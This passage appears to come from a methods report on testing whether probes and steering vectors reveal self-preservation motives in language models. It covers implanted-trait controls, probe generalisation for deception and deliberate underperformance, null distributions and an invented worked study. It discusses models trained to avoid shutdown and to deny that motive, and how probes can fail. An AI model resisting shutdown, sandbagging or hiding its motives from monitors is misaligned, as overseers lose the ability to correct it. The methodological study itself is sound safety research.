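A weaker trait would make the test more demanding. The models trained on Qwen's own rewrites showed less self-preservation, so a researcher could check whether her method still detects the trait in them. Further ordinary training might also weaken the trait to intermediate strengths. In a separate experiment on a larger model, de la Fuente and Conmy found that such training erased up to 88% of a trained behaviour, though they ran this only once. A positive control therefore needs a fresh behavioural test just before the probe study, in case the trait has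 faded.

### Why an implanted trait may be easier to find

Passing a positive control doesn't guarantee that a method would find a motive that arose in ordinary training. An implanted trait is likely to be unusually strong and consistent, because over a thousand examples all reinforce it. It is also explicit, whereas safety training may have taught an ordinary model to deny the same motive. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained only a small add-on to the network, which limits the change in each weight matrix to 32 dimensions out of thousands, so the resulting difference in activations may be more compact than one that developed gradually.

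Smith and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on examples directly shapes what a model does, and may teach a reflex without any corresponding belief or goal. To find out whether it also taught a belief or goal, researchers would have to ask the same questions about the fine-tuned model as about any other. Even training a model on documents that present a claim as true sometimes fails to make the model believe it.

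A failed positive control is more informative than a successful one. If a probe can't find a motive that 1,362 examples state outright, its failure to find one in an ordinary model means very little. Finding such an explicit motive is an easy test to pass. A harder test would use a model trained to act to protect its operation while denying in conversation that it wants to.

### Five kinds of new data

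Researchers often report that a probe works on held-out data, but held-out data can differ from the training data a little or a lot. The ranking below is this report's own synthesis.

| New data | What passing shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random items from the same set | The probe did more than fit noise in its training prompts | Shared templates and storylines |
| New scenario families | It works beyond particular storylines | The style of one author or one generating model |
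| An independently written dataset | It doesn't depend on that style | A broader idea, such as danger |
| A new behaviour | It predicts something other than the response used in training | A general tendency, such as disobedience |
| A new model | The finding isn't peculiar to one network | Something that many models learn from similar data |

To test a probe on a new behaviour, a researcher might train it on choices between two letters and then use it to predict whether an agent copies its own files to another server. To test a new model, she usually has to fit a new probe, because activations have different meanings in different networks. She should keep every other choice from the first study, including the rule for choosing a layer. At each level, she should calculate uncertainty over the new units, such as scenario families, rather than over individual prompts.

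Raj's 190 test questions about survival instinct come from the same collection as the training questions, so the correlation of 0.945 belongs in the first row.

Deception probes can perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* used ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. Probes trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard deception probe, trained on simple facts under honest and deceptive instructions, averaged 0.689 on the same datasets. On one it scored 0.374, which means it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The near-perfect scores may depend on quirks of each dataset.

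Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one dataset of role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three others:

| Test data | AUC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|
| Admitting or denying insider trading when questioned | 0.874 |
| Reporting on a trade to a manager | 0.706 |
| Deliberately underperforming on a test | 0.606 |

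Probes trained directly on the new datasets reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two about insider trading and 0.869 on the one about underperforming. The activations therefore contained information that could separate honest from deceptive answers, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer well to these datasets. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because an earlier study found it transferred best. If that study used the same test data, even the lower scores are slightly too high.

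A probe may fail on new data because the model has no common representation of the trait, or because the probe learned the wrong features from its training prompts. Yoo and Skapars found evidence for the second explanation. They had a language model describe 100 directions in the role-play data and rate how well each would apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated directions raised its score on the reports to a manager from 0.706 to 0.881, without using any labels from that dataset. On deliberate underperformance, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

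New datasets protect a result only if the researcher doesn't use them to choose the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares many probes trained with different instructions. The probe with the best average on separate validation data beat the standard probe by 0.032 on average. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores on that dataset gave a gain of 0.108. The paper calls this second figure a ceiling and explains how it was obtained.

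Part of the larger gain is real, because the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Different kinds of deception seem to need different probes. The same may be true of threats of shutdown, deletion and replacement, which is a reason to report results for each separately.

### Locking the test and writing down the plan

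Nested selection keeps the code from using test data too early, but it can't stop a researcher from looking at the results and trying again. A locked test set helps prevent this. The researcher writes the final prompts, or has someone else write them, and doesn't use them until every choice is final. Luo and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each steering direction before seeing any final results, so anyone can check that the directions didn't change afterwards.

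Preregistration goes further by fixing the analysis in a dated plan. For a shutdown study, the plan should state which of the four claims the study tests, which scenario families belong to each split, which layers and token positions the researcher will search, how she will choose among them, and what result would count against the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology adopted preregistration and registered reports after many of its findings failed to replicate. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

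A brain imaging study shows how much depends on such choices, even when nobody is trying to get a particular result. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in specific brain regions, using its usual methods. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

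For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, 21.4% to 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four teams used methods that gave a significant result, so someone who wanted one could have found a defensible way to get it.

The teams' brain maps agreed better than their conclusions did, and even teams with very similar maps gave different answers. The results varied about as much when the researchers applied one method of setting thresholds and one set of brain region boundaries to every team's maps, although they had suspected that differences in these choices were responsible. Combining the maps from all the teams produced a clear consensus on several hypotheses. Researchers in the field who bet on the results expected far more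 significant findings than there were.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that preregistration would reduce each team's freedom but would not remove this variation, because 70 teams could preregister 70 different plans. They recommend sharing complete maps as well as the parts that pass a threshold. They also recommend analysing the same data in several ways, which they call multiverse analysis.

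The counterpart of a complete brain map is a table of results for every layer and token position searched, not only the best one. A multiverse analysis of a shutdown probe might combine eight layers, three token positions, two kinds of probe and four ways of wording the prompts, for 192 versions. If the model's own shutdown scores higher than another system's in 180 of them, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the researcher's choices. A result that holds in only 60 depends on them much more, and readers need to know that. Because the versions share data, the researcher can't treat them as 192 separate confirmations.

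### The cost of strict tests

Some researchers will object that these requirements would stifle a young field. Nobody knows yet what a self-preservation motive would look like inside a model, and a plan written too early could lead researchers to focus on the wrong layer or idea. Methods also change quickly, so a careful study may be out of date before it is finished.

These are good reasons to explore freely at first, but they don't justify presenting the results of exploration as a test. Luo and colleagues show that one study can include both. They discovered only after their planned analysis how strongly the swapped-label directions resembled the real vector, and this became one of the paper's main findings. They labelled it as unplanned, left the original verdict unchanged, and kept the records of failed and abandoned runs.

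Strict tests also have a statistical cost that their supporters should take seriously. Suppose a claim has to pass six independent controls, and that each has an 80% chance of giving the right answer if the claim is true. The chance of passing all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A study like this would reject a true claim about three times out of four. Each control needs more data to avoid this. Raising the chance that a true claim passes each control from 80% to 97% takes about 1.9 times as many independent scenarios, which is usually feasible in a model study, and raises the chance of passing every control to 83%. The researcher should also report the size of each difference with its uncertainty, because near misses don't show up in a list of passes and failures.

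A small team that can't run every control could start by testing the probe on scenarios where another system is shut down, drawn from scenario families not used to build it. This requires no steering or extra models. If the probe responds equally to the model's own shutdown and another system's, it supports no claim beyond the first.

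## Null distributions for such a claim, with a worked study

Suppose a probe gives higher scores to notices about the model's own shutdown than to notices about another system's. To judge whether chance could produce such a difference, a researcher needs a null distribution, and she can build one in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists many of them, warns that "different nulls answer different questions", and asks researchers to report which one they used. The six below are the most relevant to self-preservation:

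| Null | What it holds fixed | What it destroys | What a significant result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled within each scenario family | Activations and families | Any link between labels and activations within a family | The activations carry some information about the label, perhaps only through each family's wording |
| Labels swapped for whole families | The two groups of prompts in each family | Agreement between families about which group is which | The difference takes a similar form in different families |
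| Fully randomised network | Prompts, labels and architecture | Everything the model learned | Training made the information easier to read |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, plus the learned word vectors | Everything the layers learned | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| Base model or earlier checkpoint | Prompts, architecture and earlier training | The effects of later training | Later training changed the distinction |
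| Random or unrelated steering directions | Model, prompts and size of the disturbance | The direction's link to shutdown | The direction changes behaviour more than such disturbances usually do |

A researcher doesn't need to correct for the number of nulls if her claim has to beat all of them, because if any one is true, the claim will fail that null's test 95% of the time. But if she runs several tests and reports only the smallest p-value, she is selecting the best result again.

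### Shuffling prompts or swapping families

Suppose each family has 20 notices about the model's own shutdown and 20 about another system's. The researcher can shuffle the 40 labels within each family, or she can keep the two groups intact and swap their labels in some families. Winkler and colleagues call the first within-block exchangeability and the second whole-block exchangeability.

Shuffling within families is the more sensitive test, but it can't support a claim about shutdown in general. A fixed probe that has nothing to do with shutdown might respond to accidents of wording. In each of 12 new families, suppose it had an even chance of ranking the notices mostly correctly (AUC 0.8) or mostly in reverse (AUC 0.2). Under within-family shuffling, the average AUC has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so an average above roughly 0.54 is significant. The probe would exceed this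 whenever it ranked at least seven of the 12 families mostly correctly, which would happen by luck in about 39% of such studies.

Swapping the labels of whole families avoids this error because it preserves each family's quirks of wording. The real labels then produce an unusually high score only if results agree across families more than they would by chance. This is the right null for the claim that a model distinguishes its own shutdown across storylines.

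Every family must contain both kinds of notice for this to work. If some families contain only one kind, the researcher can combine families into larger units that contain both, but this leaves fewer units.

### Removing some of the training

A fully randomised network shows how much a probe can decode from the prompts when the network has learned nothing. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers gives a stricter null, because the word vectors may already reflect that "deleted" and "terminated" appear in similar texts. If the trained model beats the first null but not the second, the researcher has no good evidence that training the later layers contributed anything.

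The base model is an even stricter comparison. Its training data includes many stories about machines that face shutdown, so it may distinguish the narrator's fate from another character's. If the finished assistant distinguishes them no better, the distinction may still be real, but the researcher can't attribute it to assistant training.

She also can't assume that this training strengthens a response to shutdown, so the test should be two-sided. Davaripour cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating for resisting shutdown or modification was lower in the finished model than in the base model.

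There is usually only one base model, so it doesn't provide a distribution. The researcher can instead calculate the difference between the two models in each scenario family and test whether the differences are consistent across families. She should search for the best layer separately in each model and use plain text for both, since a base model may not know the assistant's conversation format. She could check the comparison on the models that de la Fuente and Conmy trained to value their own operation, because the original model is available and the added trait is known.

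### Other directions for steering

The number of control directions limits how small the p-value of a steering test can be. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* compared its steering direction with one random direction and found differences of 18 to 34 percentage points at the two highest strengths, all with p < 0.001. These p-values describe variation between the model's outputs. If the test is whether the steering direction differs from random directions in general, beating the only one tried gives a p-value of 1/2. Gao and colleagues used five random directions, which is enough to estimate a typical effect but can't give a p-value below 1/6.

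Random directions can also have a nonzero average effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that they made some larger Qwen models drift substantially towards English. If most random directions make a model more willing to accept shutdown, a vector that does the same is unremarkable unless its effect is much larger than theirs.

A stricter null rebuilds the steering direction after swapping the labels in random pairs of examples. These directions often still resemble the real one, and Luo and colleagues explain why more examples don't solve this. Let dᵢ be the difference in activations for pair i, and u the real direction, with length 1. With n pairs, the part of a rebuilt direction that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The whole rebuilt direction has a typical length of rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The √n cancels, so the cosine similarities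 between rebuilt and real directions have a standard deviation of about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

For the vector they audited, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of layer and dataset, the standard deviation was at least 0.44. They recommend reporting A and the full spread of similarities, which requires no further model runs.

### A null that tests nothing

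*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends random rotations as a null that takes little compute. The researcher multiplies every activation h by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the whole set of points without changing any length or angle. This makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, although it looks like a severe test because it scrambles the individual numbers.

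A ridge-penalised probe finds the weights w and threshold b that minimise

Σ loss(yᵢ, w · hᵢ + b) + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is the label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the activations become Qh, the weights Qw give exactly the same result:

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h and |Qw|² = |w|²

Every probe on the original data therefore has a counterpart on the rotated data with the same predictions and penalty. The best probe's counterpart is the best probe on the rotated data, so the two have the same accuracy on held-out prompts. With B rotations, every null result equals the real one, and the p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, however accurate the probe is.

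Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved this for logistic regression with the same penalty. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves the same property for an unpenalised logistic probe trained from zero weights, so dropping the penalty doesn't help. A difference-of-means direction also has this property, because it rotates with the activations. Accuracy may change slightly if the researcher rescales each activation to the same variance after rotating, but that change comes from the scaling, not from shutdown.

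Rotation is informative for claims about individual neurons. Some probes use an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights and so favours using few neurons. Weights of (1, 0) have an L1 total of 1. A 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), which raises the total to 1.41 but leaves the sum of squares at 1. According to *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), reordering the inputs leaves such a learner unchanged, but rotations in general do not.

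Ng simulated data with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. As the number of inputs grew, the L1 probe's error stayed very low, while the ridge probe's error rapidly approached 50%. So if an L1 probe for the model's own shutdown does much better on real activations than on rotated ones, the information is probably concentrated in a few neurons.

Rotating the activations is also informative when the researcher has already fixed a direction v. Since v · (Qh) = (Qᵀv) · h, this is the same as replacing v with a random direction.

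### A hypothetical study with 96 probes

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes its own shutdown from another system's. She writes 12 scenario families, such as a budget cut, a security breach and a move to new servers. Each has 40 prompts specifying which of two systems the model is and which one the operators will shut down. She balances the combinations so that neither fact alone predicts whether the model will be shut down. The model has 32 layers, and she saves activations at three token positions in each layer, which gives 96 possible probes.

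1. **Split.** She sets one family aside for testing and keeps 11 for training.
2. **Search.** Within the 11 training families, she leaves out one at a time, trains all 96 probes on the other ten and scores them on the one left out. She keeps the layer and position with the best average AUC.
3. **Test.** She refits that probe on all 11 training families and scores it once on the test family.
4. **Repeat.** She does this with each family as the test family and averages the 12 scores. The result is 0.71.
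5. **Swap.** She swaps the labels "own" and "other" in some of the families and repeats steps 1 to 4, including the search. She does this for every possible combination of swapped families.
6. **Compare.** There are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, including the real labels. In 20 of them the score is at least 0.71, so the p-value is 20/4,096, or about 0.005.

This p-value is for the whole procedure and doesn't show which layers hold the information. To find those layers, she tabulates the average held-out AUC of all 96 probes, without choosing between them. The highest is 0.74, at layer 18. After each swap she recalculates the table and keeps only its highest value. 95% of these maximums are below 0.68, so she can report as significant every layer and position that scores above 0.68 with the real labels. She should still give 0.71 as the estimate of accuracy, because 0.74 is the highest of 96 scores.

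### Why the number of families limits the test

If the researcher swaps the labels in all 12 families, the refitted probe simply learns the opposite labels. It chooses the same layer, makes the same distinctions and gets the same score. The real labels therefore always tie with their mirror image, and with G families the smallest possible p-value is

2 / 2^G

| Families | Combinations of labels | Smallest possible p-value |
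|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

With five families, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, however clear it looks. Writing 4,000 prompts per family instead of 40 would make each family's score more precise but wouldn't change any number in this table.

Economists have the same problem when their data come from only a few villages or regions. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that estimates the effect separately in each cluster and then flips the signs of the estimates. This test also needs at least six clusters for the 0.05 level and five for the 0.10 level.

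Six families is a bare minimum, and with six this test can reach 0.05 only if all the effects are in the same direction. Suppose five families show an effect in one direction and the sixth shows a small effect in the other. Flipping the sixth makes the average effect larger than the real one. The real result, this flipped version and their two mirror images are then four of the 64 combinations that match or exceed the real result in size, so the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.0625.

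A researcher can halve the smallest possible p-value by fixing a direction and predicting its sign before seeing the test families. Flipping all the labels then reverses the score's sign instead of leaving the score unchanged, so with five families the minimum is 1/32, or about 0.031.

The count also assumes that the families are independent. If one language model wrote all 12 from the same instructions, they may share a style, and there may be fewer than 12 independent units.

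### The size of the effect

A p-value of 0.005 doesn't measure how much training contributed, so the researcher makes 99 randomised versions of the network and runs the whole search on each. Their average score is 0.56, and none reaches the trained network's 0.71, so the p-value against random networks is 1/100. The gain from training is 0.71 − 0.56 = 0.15.

To estimate how much this gain might vary with other scenarios, she calculates it for each family. The 12 values are 0.31, 0.27, 0.24, 0.22, 0.19, 0.17, 0.15, 0.12, 0.09, 0.06, 0.01 and −0.03. She then uses a method called the bootstrap. She draws 12 families at random from these, allowing repeats, averages their gains, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.09 to 0.21.

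She should draw whole families rather than individual prompts. Gao and colleagues similarly resampled complete groups of related examples in their main analyses. Raj resampled individual questions, which suits a claim about more questions of the same kind. For a claim about new storylines, resampling individual prompts would leave out the differences between families and make the interval too narrow.

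Bootstrap methods can be unreliable with few clusters. In simulations for *Inference on quantile processes with a finite number of clusters* (2023), one such method found false effects in up to 20.9% of cases with five clusters, when the rate should have been 5%. With 20 clusters, the excess was mild. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review, reports that another popular bootstrap method seems to require the clusters to be quite similar.

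Cai and colleagues offer an alternative interval, made up of every effect size that the sign-flipping test would not reject. For the 12 gains, it runs from about 0.08 to 0.22, slightly wider than the bootstrap's. The same test gives a p-value for the gain itself. The 12 gains add up to 1.80, and only three patterns of signs give a total at least that large: all positive (1.86), only the 0.01 negative (1.84), and the real one, with only the 0.03 negative. Counting their mirror images, 6 of the 4,096 patterns are at least this extreme, so the p-value is about 0.0015.

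Both intervals are probably a little too narrow because the 12 probes share most of their training families. Freezing one probe and testing it on new families would avoid this.

### What each result allows her to write

Here are three invented outcomes, with the strongest sentence that each would support:

| Outcome | Strongest justified sentence | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on part of every family predicts the rest (p = 0.001, labels shuffled within families). It doesn't transfer reliably to new families (p = 0.21, whole families swapped). | "The activations contain information about whose shutdown a prompt describes, but we found no clear evidence that it takes the same form across scenario families." | "The model has a general concept of its own shutdown." |
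| The worked result: p = 0.005 with whole families swapped, and a gain of 0.15 over random networks (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22). | "Training made the difference between the model's own shutdown and another system's easier to read, in a form that carries over to new scenario families." | "The model treats its own shutdown as something to avoid." |
| The worked result, plus steering. In new families, a frozen direction changes how often the model accepts its own shutdown, by more than any of 99 random directions or vectors for ruthlessness and dishonesty. | "A direction that distinguishes the model's own shutdown also influences whether it accepts shutdown, and the effect is larger than those of the other directions we tested." | "The model wants to survive." |

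The third outcome still does not establish a self-preservation claim, because it does not show that the model represents its shutdown as bad. The researcher would also need the controls for avoidance, such as renaming the model and threatening only its task. If those succeeded too, she could write that the model represents its own continuation as something to protect and that this representation influences its behaviour. "Wants" would still be a poor word, since many readers would take it to imply a feeling or a conscious aim.

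Davaripour shows this restraint well, describing a preference for keeping a process running as a "self-preservation-like response within the benchmark".

The interval should also determine how she describes a result that isn't significant. If the gain over random networks had an interval from −0.03 to 0.05, she could write that any gain is probably small. If the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.25, she could say only that the study was too imprecise to show whether any gain is small.

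### The cost for large models

Swapping labels requires almost no additional computing because the researcher runs her 480 prompts through the model only once and saves the activations. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the activations for all 96 combinations of layer and position take up about 380 megabytes.

Repeating the search 4,096 times sounds expensive, but for ridge regression most of the work doesn't depend on the labels. The predictions for held-out prompts are

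predictions = M × labels

where M depends only on the activations and the penalty. The procedure leaves out either one family or two at a time, which gives 12 + 66 = 78 different training sets. She therefore needs to calculate 78 × 96 = 7,488 versions of M, each from at most 440 training prompts, and can reuse them for every combination of labels. Because of the mirror images, she needs only half of the 4,096 combinations.

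Random networks require new runs of the model but no training. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion operations per token, so 480 prompts of 200 tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A few current AI chips can do this in about a minute. Anyone who can already run the model can therefore test 99 random networks, though handling so many large sets of weights may take longer than the calculations.

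Steering nulls take more computation than the others because the model has to produce new answers for every direction. Testing 99 random directions in a scenario like the blackmail experiment, with 50 runs each, would take 4,950 long transcripts for a single steering strength. The researcher can reduce this number by first measuring the probability of a single answer, such as KEEP or STOP, and then generating full transcripts for fewer directions. As with random networks, she needs at least 20 directions for a p-value below 0.05.

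Access to models can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. A company that releases an assistant's weights may still keep the base model private, though its own staff can run all of these comparisons.

### When the rival explanation is a confound

These p-values don't distinguish self-preservation from other explanations that also make the null false. Suppose the notices about the model's own shutdown are more urgent than the others in every family. A probe that detects only urgency will transfer well to new families and score higher with the true labels than with any swap of them. Its p-value could be as low as 0.0005 with 12 families and about 0.000002 with 20, so more data would make the researcher more confident that the probe detects self-preservation when it detects only urgency.

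Bayes' rule shows why. After seeing the result, the odds of the two explanations are

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | self-preservation) / P(result | urgency)

If both explanations predict a high score, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however small the p-value is. To change the odds, the researcher needs an experiment where the two explanations predict different results.

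She can sometimes account for urgency in the null distribution by shuffling labels only among equally urgent notices, much as Tafazoli and colleagues shuffled within rewarded and unrewarded trials. If the real labels still do better than the shuffled ones, urgency can't be the whole explanation.

Such a null also assumes that the labels are interchangeable within each group. Luo and colleagues tested how much their results depended on a similar assumption. Three of the four steering vectors in their positive-control study passed the full test, but none passed when they allowed for a small departure from that assumption. If the own-shutdown notices are even slightly more urgent than their supposed matches, a large study may detect the difference in urgency instead.

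If every notice about the model's own shutdown is urgent and no other notice is, the researcher has no matched prompts to shuffle. The researcher has to write calm notices about the model's own shutdown and urgent ones about another system's shutdown.
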